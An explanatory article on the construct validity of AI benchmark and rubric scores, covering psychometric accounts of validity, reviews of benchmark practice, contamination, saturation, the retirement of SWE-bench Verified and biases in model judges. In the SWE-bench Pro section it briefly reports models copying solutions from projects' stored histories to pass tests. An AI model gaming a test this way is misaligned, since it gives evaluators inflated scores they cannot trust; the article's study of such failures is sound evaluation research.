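# Construct validity of AI evaluation scores and the interpretation of gaps between rubrics

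## What it means for a score to be valid

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the property it is named for. The idea comes from psychological and educational testing, where researchers had to work out whether an intelligence test measures intelligence or something else, such as schooling. It matters for AI because developers, buyers and regulators now compare systems by their scores for properties such as reasoning, helpfulness, safety and transparency.

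Nobody can observe a model's helpfulness directly. A tester grades its answers and infers from them how helpful it is. Psychologists call an inferred property like this a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and AI researchers apply the same idea to models. They usually measure constructs with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. When there is no answer key, a person or another model grades the answers using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

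Suppose language model A scores 85 out of 100 on a helpfulness test and 50 on a test of auditability, meaning how well an outsider can reconstruct and check what the system did. Model B scores 75 and 70. These scores support the claim that A is more helpful only if "helpfulness" is defined clearly enough that two people could agree on what counts as more of it, and if the ten-point gap reflects a difference in that property rather than in answer length or a grader's taste. The same conditions apply to the claim that B is easier to audit. Nobody has yet established how a point on one scale compares with a point on the other.

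### A reliable test can still be invalid

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error, from 0 to 1. Classical test theory, which *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (2015) summarises, splits each observed score O into a true score T and a random error E:

O = T + E

If the errors are unrelated to the true scores T, the variance of the observed scores O is the variance of T plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is then the variance of T divided by the variance of O.

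Suppose the helpfulness test gives one point for every ten words in a model's average answer, up to 100 points. Model A averages about 850 words and Model B about 750, so they score about 85 and 75. On a second run with fresh questions, A gets 84 and B gets 76. If the scores of many models have a variance of 100, and error accounts for 4 of that, the reliability is 96/100, or 0.96. This is excellent by the usual standards, even though the test measures only the length of answers.

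The term "true score" is misleading. Borsboom points out in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003) that classical test theory defines a true score as the expected score on a particular test. Every test therefore measures its own true score, whatever the test is called. High reliability means that repeating the test would give much the same score, but it doesn't establish what the score measures. Schimmack concludes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even replicable results are uninformative without valid measures.

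Cronbach and Meehl showed how to put rough limits on how much of a test's reliable variance reflects the construct. Their example is a test of creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If the test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least .40², or 16 per cent, of its reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If it also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, then .60², or 36 per cent, is a lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. This bound is tentative, because the test and the task might overlap in something other than creativity. These limits put the creative share between 36 and 84 per cent. Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single coefficient could generally express construct validity.

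### How a test misses its construct

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, sorted the failures into two kinds. A test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, which he called construct underrepresentation. An auditability test has this fault if it checks whether a system keeps logs but not whether the logs match what the system did. A test may also be too broad and pick up stable differences in something else, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. The word counter is an extreme case of this. Messick thought both faults were present in every assessment, so the useful question is how much of each a given test has.

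Factors irrelevant to the skill being tested can make scores too low or too high. A science test with long, difficult passages understates what poor readers know about science, and a reading test built on a well-known text overstates the reading ability of anyone who already knows it. The second problem occurs on a large scale with language models. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, notes that their training data may contain the test items, in which case a test may measure memory for the answers instead of skill at the task.

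Omissions are harder to spot because the score doesn't show what was left out. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the capabilities listed under the EU's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to the Act, 61.6 per cent concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2 per cent concerned reliability of performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A "safety" score averaged from those benchmarks would therefore not cover loss of control at all.

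What counts as irrelevant depends on how the construct is defined. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas. This skill arguably contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of "mathematical power", which includes communication. Similarly, people who disagree about whether helpfulness includes politeness will disagree about whether a test that rewards politeness is a valid measure of helpfulness.

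### The evidence a tester can collect

Content evidence concerns whether the tasks fairly sample everything the construct covers. Cronbach and Meehl's procedure was to define the universe of possible items and sample from it systematically. Freiesleben adds that benchmark designers usually attend to the statistics of sampling but neglect to justify why their tasks and their definition of an error suit the construct.

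Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same construct. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different constructs, and a tester needs both. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of MATH and FrontierMath, two mathematics benchmarks. If scores on MATH track scores on FrontierMath no better than they track scores on a geography or history quiz, there is little reason to say that the two measure mathematical ability, as opposed to a general knack for benchmarks. (Psychologists check for this with a matrix of traits and methods, which also exposes agreement that comes only from a shared format.)

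Predictive evidence links the score to an outcome measured apart from the test. For Model A, that outcome might be the share of customers whose problem it solves in a month of real use. *Measurement Without Validity* treats such prediction as a central requirement for AI agents, and describes benchmark success and value in deployment as systematically disconnected.

### Scores whose parts should correlate, and scores whose parts need not

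Before testing whether the items of a rubric hang together, an evaluator has to decide whether they ought to. In a reflective score all the items are effects of one underlying trait. The usual model, for item i, is

yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

where η is the trait, λᵢ is the strength of its effect on the item, and εᵢ is error. If η rises, every item with a positive λ should tend to rise with it, so the items correlate. General intelligence is the textbook case.

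A formative score works the other way round. Its items make up the total, as in

F = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

with weights w that somebody has chosen or estimated. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* (2010), a set of standards for health measurement that a panel of experts agreed on, uses the example of a stress scale that counts job loss, a death in the family and divorce. These events add up to a stressful year, but there is no reason for them to occur together. The panel concluded that internal consistency, the degree to which items correlate with one another, is irrelevant to such a scale.

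This mistake is easy to make in practice. The common statistic for internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha, which for k standardised items with an average correlation r equals kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Five items with an average correlation of .50 give an alpha of .83. With an average correlation of .05, they give .21, which is too low by the conventions for reflective scales. Suppose that Model B's 70 for auditability comes from five such items: logs, version records, documentation, access for outside testers, and a procedure for reporting incidents. A developer may well have good logs and no access for outsiders. An analyst who deleted items until alpha was acceptable would have a more consistent scale that measured less of auditability. Governance scores often combine items like these, which need not correlate, and *From Vision to Validation* (2025), which builds an index of AI adoption for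 the Gulf states, models its governance part as formative.

Even for a reflective score, a high alpha does not by itself establish validity. Twenty near-copies of one question would correlate strongly whether or not they measured the trait well. Cronbach and Meehl warned that "high internal consistency may lower validity", since correlations among items support a test only where the theory of the trait calls for them.

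Some methodologists reject formative measurement altogether. Edwards (2011) argues in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* that treating measures as causes of a construct rests on ideas about constructs, measures and causality that are difficult to defend. Because his objection is to the causal claim, it applies less to someone who says openly that "auditability" is shorthand for a weighted checklist, but that person must then justify the items and weights without appealing to a hidden trait behind them.

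### Four accounts of what validity is

Testing theorists agree on much of this advice but disagree about what validity is. The disagreement matters in practice because the evaluator of Models A and B would look for something different under each account.

Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with tests that can't be checked against an unquestioned outside standard. They held that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a system of laws that connect it to other constructs and, at some points, to observable things. The laws may be statistical, and in psychology they are usually rough. In their example, scores on a test correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using the scores to predict sweating requires no interpretation, but claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety does, since it might instead measure academic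 ambition. Further results help to decide between these interpretations. The test correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. All of these results fit the theory of anxiety, while the near-zero correlations count against ambition.

A failed prediction can mean that the test doesn't measure the construct, that the theory is wrong, or that the study was poorly done. Suppose the theory of auditability predicts that investigators will reconstruct an incident faster with a high-scoring system, but they are no faster with the higher-scoring Model B than with Model A. An evaluator could blame the test or revise the theory. Revising the theory would change what "auditability" means, however, and Cronbach and Meehl required new data before anyone relied on the revised version. They also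 held that a user who rejects the test author's theory cannot rely on the author's validation and must validate the test for the construct as the user defines it.

Messick combined the separate types of validity into one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations people put on a score and the actions they base on it. Content, process, scoring structure, generality, relations to other measures and consequences are all aspects of that judgement. Including consequences is controversial, but a harmful result of testing counts against validity only when it stems from something the test left out or wrongly let in. Suppose a bank rejects Model A because it scored 50. If A scored 50 only because the test recognised one format of log file, the lost contract is evidence against the test. But if A really does resist inspection, the loss raises a question of policy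 and doesn't count against the score's validity.

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this uses one word for two incompatible concerns: support for what a score means and support for what people do with it. Messick had already replied to critics of this kind that values are part of a score's meaning from the start, even in its label. Calling a score "helpfulness", for example, implies that a high score is good. That seems right about labels, but it does not show that a score's meaning and its use need the same kind of evidence.

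Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, keeps the broad scope and makes it more orderly. An evaluator writes out the argument that leads from test responses to the final claim, and then checks each inference and the assumptions under it. For Model A the chain might run as follows:

- graders applied the rubric correctly to these answers;
- the model would score about 85 on other questions of the same kind;
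- scores on such questions reflect helpfulness in general;
- a company should therefore put Model A on its help desk.

More ambitious claims need more support, so the evidence for the second line falls well short of what the fourth needs. Kane also separates interpretation from use more clearly than Messick did. An interpretation can be valid even when a use that rests on it is not. This distinction partly answers Cizek's complaint.

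Borsboom thinks most of this literature is about something other than validity. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. In his dissertation, Borsboom calls validity a property of the test that does not come in degrees, and reserves "validation" for finding out whether a test has it. He finds it incoherent to say both that a test measures attitudes and that attitudes do not exist. Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2009), in *The end of construct validity*, defend the same view in terms of whether an instrument is sensitive to variation in the attribute.

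He objects that networks describe attributes too loosely. Suppose a theory defines intelligence as whatever goes up with general knowledge and down with criminal behaviour. Many properties that are plainly not intelligence fit that description. On the causal account, a researcher should study how the attribute produces the answers and spend less effort on correlations with other tests.

Borsboom defends the causal claim only for differences between people. Einstein outscored John because he was more intelligent, but it does not follow that something called intelligence inside Einstein produced his answers. Likewise, a difference in helpfulness could explain why model A outscores model B even if A has no internal helpfulness component. The account fits a formative total badly. A developer's logging practice can cause a tick in the log column, but if auditability is only the name of the sum,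 there is no further attribute for the total to measure.

### Freiesleben's case for networks

Freiesleben, a philosopher at LMU Munich, chooses Cronbach and Meehl's account as the most suitable of these for researchers who use benchmark results to attribute capabilities such as reasoning to language models.

Freiesleben's objection to the causal account is that nobody has explained what it would mean for a language model to have a reasoning capability, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Research on the internal workings of models might one day answer this, but the mechanisms he cites are for narrow things: facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge, and addition. A strict defender of the causal view could conclude that benchmarks measure no capabilities. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because people use capability language to describe and predict what models do,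 and it can serve that purpose whether or not the capabilities are real. A looser defender could identify a capability with the behaviour itself, but success at one kind of task does not cause success at another, so the account would no longer be causal.

His complaint about Messick and Kane is different. They concentrate on what people may infer from a score and give little help with defining the construct, which is the hard part for a contested notion like reasoning.

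In Freiesleben's procedure, researchers define the network before they build any benchmarks. He starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of human mental abilities that treats reasoning as a weighted composite of narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence, solving a syllogism or planning several steps ahead. In the network, reasoning should also rise with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. Researchers then build and check a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and test whether the scores of many models show the expected pattern. Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which contradicts the theory. Freiesleben admits that no rule settles such conflicts. For now he would suspect the benchmarks first, because the methods for validating them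 are new.

Borsboom's published arguments suggest he might answer that too many properties will fit the network. Freiesleben foresees this and replies that networks in psychology are thin because it is hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas it is easy to run more benchmarks on the same model. But more benchmarks add data, and Borsboom's complaint was about theory. More correlations rule out properties only if the theory predicted them, and the theory here is borrowed from human psychology. Freiesleben grants that reasoning may have a different place in the network for a language model than for a person.

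A defender of the causal account could also say that Freiesleben asks for too much when he looks for reasoning inside the model, since Borsboom's claim is about differences between test-takers. This reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the attribute still has to exist and someone still has to say what differs between Model A and Model B.

Messick and Kane are closer to Freiesleben than his contrast suggests. Messick wanted a theory of the domain to guide the choice of tasks, and evidence that test-takers use the processes the theory describes. He also treated the intended consequences of testing as part of the construct's network. Kane accepts, as Freiesleben acknowledges, that claims about theoretical constructs typically need such a network. Kane could add that many useful claims are more modest. For example, predicting that model A will do about as well on further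 questions of the same kind requires a good sample of questions but no theory of helpfulness.

Freiesleben allows that the accounts may be complementary, and that networks would benefit from the inferential tradition once there are better theories of capabilities and attention turns to the legal and ethical implications of scores. For auditability, those implications matter from the start, because people measure it to decide whether to trust or deploy a system. His argument is strongest for reasoning, where nobody is sure what the word means when applied to a model. But people define auditability by what an auditor needs to do, so Kane's chain from score to decision looks like the better place to start.

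## How a concept becomes a score, and where validity is lost

To build a benchmark, researchers define a concept, choose tasks, write criteria for a good answer, set a rule that turns answers into a number, and state what the number means. A mistake in one step carries into the steps that follow. For example, if the helpfulness test for Models A and B contains only questions about refunds, even careful grading will produce a precise score for handling refunds rather than for helpfulness in general.

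Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks to see how researchers handle these steps. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences for "benchmark" together with "LLM" (large language model) or "language model". Of the 2,189 matches, 522 passed a first screening by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Twenty-nine experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. One main reviewer coded each article, using a fixed list of questions about its concept, tasks, scoring and claims. The team reviewed 46 articles twice, and agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the percentages are approximate.

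### Defining the concept

Of the articles, 78.2 per cent defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Only about 41 per cent of all the articles therefore had a widely accepted definition.

Researchers can still measure a contested concept if they choose one definition and say what it leaves out. Bean and colleagues add that it helps to state what does not count, such as repeating a memorised answer when the concept is reasoning. A simple way to detect a vague definition is to have two people apply it separately to the same cases. If two auditors read the same definition of auditability and disagree about which of ten systems are auditable, scoring the systems more carefully won't resolve the disagreement.

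Most of the benchmarks (61.2 per cent) treated their concept as having several parts, and each part needs its own score. A buyer would want to know whether Model A's 50 for auditability came from complete logs and no access for outside testers, or from mediocre marks on both.

### Choosing the tasks

Of the benchmarks, 12.3 per cent used only data that was easy to get, and another 27.0 per cent used such data for part of the test. Only 17.1 per cent used random sampling from a defined range of tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks.

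Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on AIME is therefore weak evidence of how well it solves problems with large numbers, which are hard for language models. Evaluators can catch this by listing the kinds of task that the concept covers and counting how many items fall under each.

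Tasks can also require skills unrelated to the concept being measured. Of the benchmarks, 21.1 per cent required answers in a structured format such as JSON. A model may reason correctly but get no credit because it misplaced a bracket. Evaluators can distinguish formatting errors from reasoning errors by testing formatting separately or allowing a second try.

### Writing the criteria and setting the scoring rule

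A criterion can be too strict, too lax, or about something the task never mentioned. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports uneven criteria in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. Generic advice on digitising business records passed with a brief suggestion to consult a professional, while cut-off questions about diabetes in pregnancy had strict rubrics. A benchmark's builder can look for these faults before testing any model by writing several good answers in different styles and several bad ones, then grading them all. A good answer that fails, or a bad one that passes, points to a fault in the criteria.

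A scoring rule can make scores less valid even when the criteria are good. At least part of the scoring in 81.3 per cent of the benchmarks used exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the key. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it can reject correct answers. One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asks for the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50. Truong and colleagues found that the automatic grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the prices in the question have two decimals. Model judges, which are language models that grade answers, can treat the two as equivalent, but they also make errors. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1 per cent of the benchmarks used model judges.

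Only 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, a reader can't tell from the reported comparison whether a lead of a few points exceeds sampling error.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations and tried them out on GSM8K.

| Recommendation | What they found in GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define the concept | Clear about the tasks and the aim of probing informal reasoning, but reading comprehension and logic have no separate scores |
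| Measure only that concept | Slips in arithmetic can lower the score; a calculator should be part of the test |
| Choose representative tasks | Varied starting prompts and human checks, but no reworded versions of questions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | All questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | No secret reserve of questions; models do worse on new questions of the same kind |
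| Use statistics to compare models | Several runs, with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis |
| Justify the claim to validity | Explains how it differs from other problem sets, but not how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general |

They concluded that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, but that claims about "logical reasoning" need more support. The popsicle question suggests a limit to such checklists. A sensibly designed benchmark can still use a grader that rejects correct answers, and someone has to read the graded answers to notice the problem.

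### Stating the claim

About half of the articles (53.4 per cent) offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue, as Kane does, that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. They ask whether the claim is about something directly measurable or a construct, whether the test measured that thing, and whether the inference depends on an intermediate construct.

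Suppose Model A correctly answers 90 of 100 questions drawn at random from a textbook on linear algebra. The narrowest claim is that it would correctly answer about 90 per cent of the book's other questions. Random sampling supports this claim without a theory of reasoning, provided that the model has not memorised the sampled answers.

A university might want to claim that the model would do well in its algebra examination, which has longer questions than the textbook test and gives marks for working. To support this claim with predictive evidence, the university would need to give both tests to many models and check whether the textbook scores predict the examination marks. If they do, it can use the textbook test for this purpose even if nobody agrees on what skill both tests measure.

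The claim that Model A is good at mathematical reasoning needs far more support, starting with a definition of mathematical reasoning. If the definition includes finding proofs, spotting errors and turning practical problems into equations, a textbook of routine exercises leaves most of it out. The score should also correlate with other tests of mathematical reasoning, and less strongly with tests of recall. An evaluator could rewrite the 100 questions with new numbers and unfamiliar notation. If accuracy fell to 60 per cent, much of the original score probably depended on familiar wording. If it stayed at 88 per cent, memory of the wording would be a poor explanation for the score, but the skill might still be confined to linear algebra.

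Salaudeen and colleagues work through a similar series for GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts answered 65 per cent correctly, while skilled non-experts answered 34 per cent correctly, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. This gap is good evidence that the questions require specialist knowledge. But the original GPQA paper did not test whether scores predict results in real graduate examinations, and it did not separate reasoning from memorised knowledge. Its evidence is therefore much stronger for a claim about answering such questions than for a claim about general reasoning.

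The framework has no unit of distance, so two evaluators could disagree about how far an algebra examination is from an algebra textbook. Salaudeen and colleagues describe their own ratings of the GPQA claims as subjective. For claims about constructs, the framework also relies on Cronbach and Meehl's networks, which Salaudeen and colleagues say do not yet exist for AI. Its practical advantage is that a score that fails to measure reasoning can still support a narrower claim. Salaudeen and colleagues also want stronger evidence when the possible harm is greater, so a claim about reasoning in medical triage needs more support than one about puzzle games.

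### The objection to "general" benchmarks

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can measure a general capability such as "language understanding" or "visual understanding", because every dataset is finite, specific and tied to a context.

Their evidence came from two of the most influential benchmarks of the time. GLUE, a test of "general language understanding", started from 30 proposals collected in an informal survey of its creators' colleagues. Its creators filtered these mainly on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. The final tasks did not systematically cover the skills that understanding a language requires, such as handling negation. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, took its categories from an existing English dictionary database. A study of the 2011 version traced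 45 per cent of its images to the United States and only about 1 per cent each to China and India.

A finite sample can represent a large population if someone has defined the population and sampled from it properly. Nobody had done either for language understanding, so the objection to GLUE is stronger than a complaint that it is finite. Raji and colleagues did not think adding tasks would help. They wanted benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, and other methods, such as audits and error analysis, for broader questions.

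Later researchers accepted the objection but disagreed about how to respond. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats it and traces the problem to missing definitions. Bean and colleagues adapt Raji's definition of a benchmark, but they offer a checklist for building better ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) still aims to measure broad abilities. So does Freiesleben, who would use a theory of reasoning to choose tasks. Choosing tasks this way would address the complaint that they are arbitrary, but not the complaint about context.

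*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites the review of 445 benchmarks as support for the critics and calls many benchmarks "largely useless". This goes further than the review, because an article that reports no evidence of validity may describe either a poor test or a good one that nobody has checked.

### Faulty items

Even with a good definition and a modest claim, individual questions can be wrong. Checking thousands by hand is expensive, so Truong and colleagues used the models' answers to decide which ones to inspect first. Their method starts from the common practice of reporting one total score. If the total captures everything that the test reveals about a model's ability θ, and the answers are otherwise independent, then the chance of answering item j correctly must have the form

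P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − zⱼ))

where zⱼ is the item's difficulty. Psychologists know this as the Rasch model. For every item, the chance of success rises with θ. Across many models, success on one item should therefore go with success on the others. An item that strong models fail and weak models pass breaks the pattern, and may have a wrong key, ambiguous wording or a faulty grader.

Truong and colleagues flagged the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks and had reviewers inspect them. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84 per cent of the flagged items were flawed. Flawed items can change rankings. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the questions were revised and second from the top afterwards. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), an article about this work, states that one in twenty benchmarks is invalid, but the paper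 gives that figure for questions in GSM8K.

The method can miss faults because many language models share training data and may make the same mistake. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. The method can also raise false alarms, because a sound item that tests a different skill can produce a negative correlation. For a formative score such as Model B's auditability checklist, the flag would mean little.

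Flaws in test items can also cancel out in the average score. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that uses model judges to find flaws in multiple-choice questions, flagged 84 per cent of the items it examined in MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. Items that appeared to have leaked were easier for models than the rest, while items with two or more writing flaws were harder. Flawed items as a whole were about as difficult as sound ones. A plausible average score is therefore poor evidence that the items are sound.

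### Contamination and optimisation for the test

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The most direct check is to test the model on newly written questions of the same kind. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) notes that scores on one test usually predict scores on similar tests of the same task, so a model that does much worse on the new questions is suspect. But the new questions might be harder, so testers should compare the model's drop in score with that of other models.

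Another check is to compare items within a test. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, in which models did better on the problems most similar to public training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32 to 62.5 per cent. Some benchmark builders also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their test files. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on those files.

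A benchmark can lose validity even if none of its questions leak into the training data. Developers keep the training methods that raise a score and drop the others, and after many rounds the remaining methods suit the quirks of that test. Bean and colleagues consider this a form of contamination. Suppose Model A's helpfulness score rises from 75 to 85 after a year of such tuning, but its customers' problems go unsolved as often as before. The model has then probably become better suited to the test without becoming more helpful.

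Progress on benchmarks is often real, though. Salaudeen and colleagues point to evidence that when a training method improves results on several benchmarks, it tends to help on new tasks as well. To tell whether a gain is real, an evaluator needs tasks that developers have not used to choose their methods.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks. For each, they took the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅, as proportions, and divided the gap by its estimated standard error:

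R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m]

The saturation index is e^(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

The count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on m, the effective number of items. The usual formula for sampling error would use the actual number, n, but Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of n to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. On a 400-item test where the best model scores 95 per cent and the fifth-best 91, the index is 0.78 (high) with m = 20 and below 0.01 (the lowest category) with m = 400. When Akhtar and colleagues used n instead across their data, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3 per cent remained in the same category. The ranking is therefore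 more trustworthy than the headline finding that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated.

Larger tests were less saturated, though this is partly because the index includes test size in its formula. Saturation was also more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5 per cent of those over five years old and 42.9 per cent of those under two. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the most consistent predictors when all the factors were analysed together. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping the test questions private reduces saturation, but this evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

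If a valid test is saturated near a perfect score, the models may have mastered the task. Top models can also cluster at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Their index does not distinguish the two cases because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. To interpret a high index value, a reader has to examine the scores and the remaining errors.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

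SWE-bench, released in 2023, asks a model to resolve a reported problem in an open-source Python project by changing its code. The model passes if its change satisfies the hidden tests that came with the human fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a smaller version as a more reliable measure of the ability to solve real software problems. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three assigned to each, and OpenAI kept 500. Scores on this version became standard in announcements of new models.

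In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82 tasks. If no model could solve those fairly, the highest fair score on all 500 tasks would be about 84 per cent. The 59.4 per cent rate is weak evidence about the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI had chosen to audit tasks that its model often failed.

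In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One called for a function named "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra features. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests covered three.

OpenAI also tested for contamination by using GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for task details they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. This shows that the models had been trained on some of the tasks, but not how many points that added to their scores.

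The two faults made each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that a later version of the software had introduced it. Because solving the stated problem is not enough to pass a task like this, whether a model passes can depend on whether it has memorized the project's history.

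OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the tests let incomplete fixes pass, so the errors could raise scores as well as lower them. A separate audit in a forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. OpenAI's estimate may be higher partly because it also counted tasks that were too easy to pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

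OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, which should reduce leaks but makes the tests harder for outsiders to check. Ganhotra objects that companies already advertise scores on internal benchmarks that nobody else can examine, and that OpenAI did not publish task-by-task verdicts for either audit. He wants every leaderboard to include a record of what reviewers removed, which hidden requirements the tests impose, what the builders did about leaks, and how models score on the cleaner part of the test. With such a record, a buyer could see whether removing the broken tasks changes a model's rank, as it did for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K.

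## What model judges add when they apply a rubric

A model judge takes in a prompt, an answer and a rubric, and returns a score for each criterion. A program then combines the scores. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, use a typical formula:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

v is 1 if the answer passes a criterion and 0 if it fails, and w is the criterion's weight (5 for critical, 3 for major and 1 for minor). Suppose Model A explains politely and in clear steps how to return a laptop, but promises the customer 60 days when the shop allows 30. If the rubric has criteria for politeness (weight 1), clear steps (3) and agreement with the shop's policy (5), the answer scores 4/9, or 44 out of 100. If the rubric leaves out the policy criterion, the same judge scores the same answer at 100.

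*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats one judge with two rubrics as two different evaluators. In its notation, a judge J with rubric r defines an evaluator M(p, x) = J(p, x; r) for prompt p and answer x. The paper warns that a judge may give a high score to an answer that invents a return period if the rubric asks only for a helpful, factual and clear answer. A helpfulness score is hard to interpret unless its publisher names the judge and prints the rubric.

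A judge also adds its own errors, even when the rubric stays the same. Researchers who study human examiners call two of these errors severity and halo. Severity is a tendency to score everything too low or, if negative, too high. Halo is a tendency to let one overall impression influence the score on every criterion. With model judges, the provider can also replace or withdraw the model, and the new version may grade differently.

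### Severity, halo and changes between versions

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured all three effects in the scoring of school essays, with hypotheses and tests fixed in advance. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving examination. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from the public ASAP collection. Each model scored each of its essays three times.

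The ENEM rubric awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies, or 1,000 in total. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below them, a spread of 219 points. On the ASAP essays, the judges' averages spread over 15 to 33 per cent of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1 per cent. A range across eleven judges will usually be wider than a gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters.

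The usual check on a judge, its correlation with human scores, cannot detect how severe the judge is, because subtracting 100 points from every essay's score leaves the correlation unchanged. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, whatever their severity. If one judge graded Model A's answers and another graded Model B's, A's ten-point lead in helpfulness could come entirely from the difference between the judges. Using one judge for both models removes the offset only if it is constant. On two of the four ASAP essay sets, the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, relative to human raters. A third set showed no such pattern, and on the fourth the pattern was reversed.

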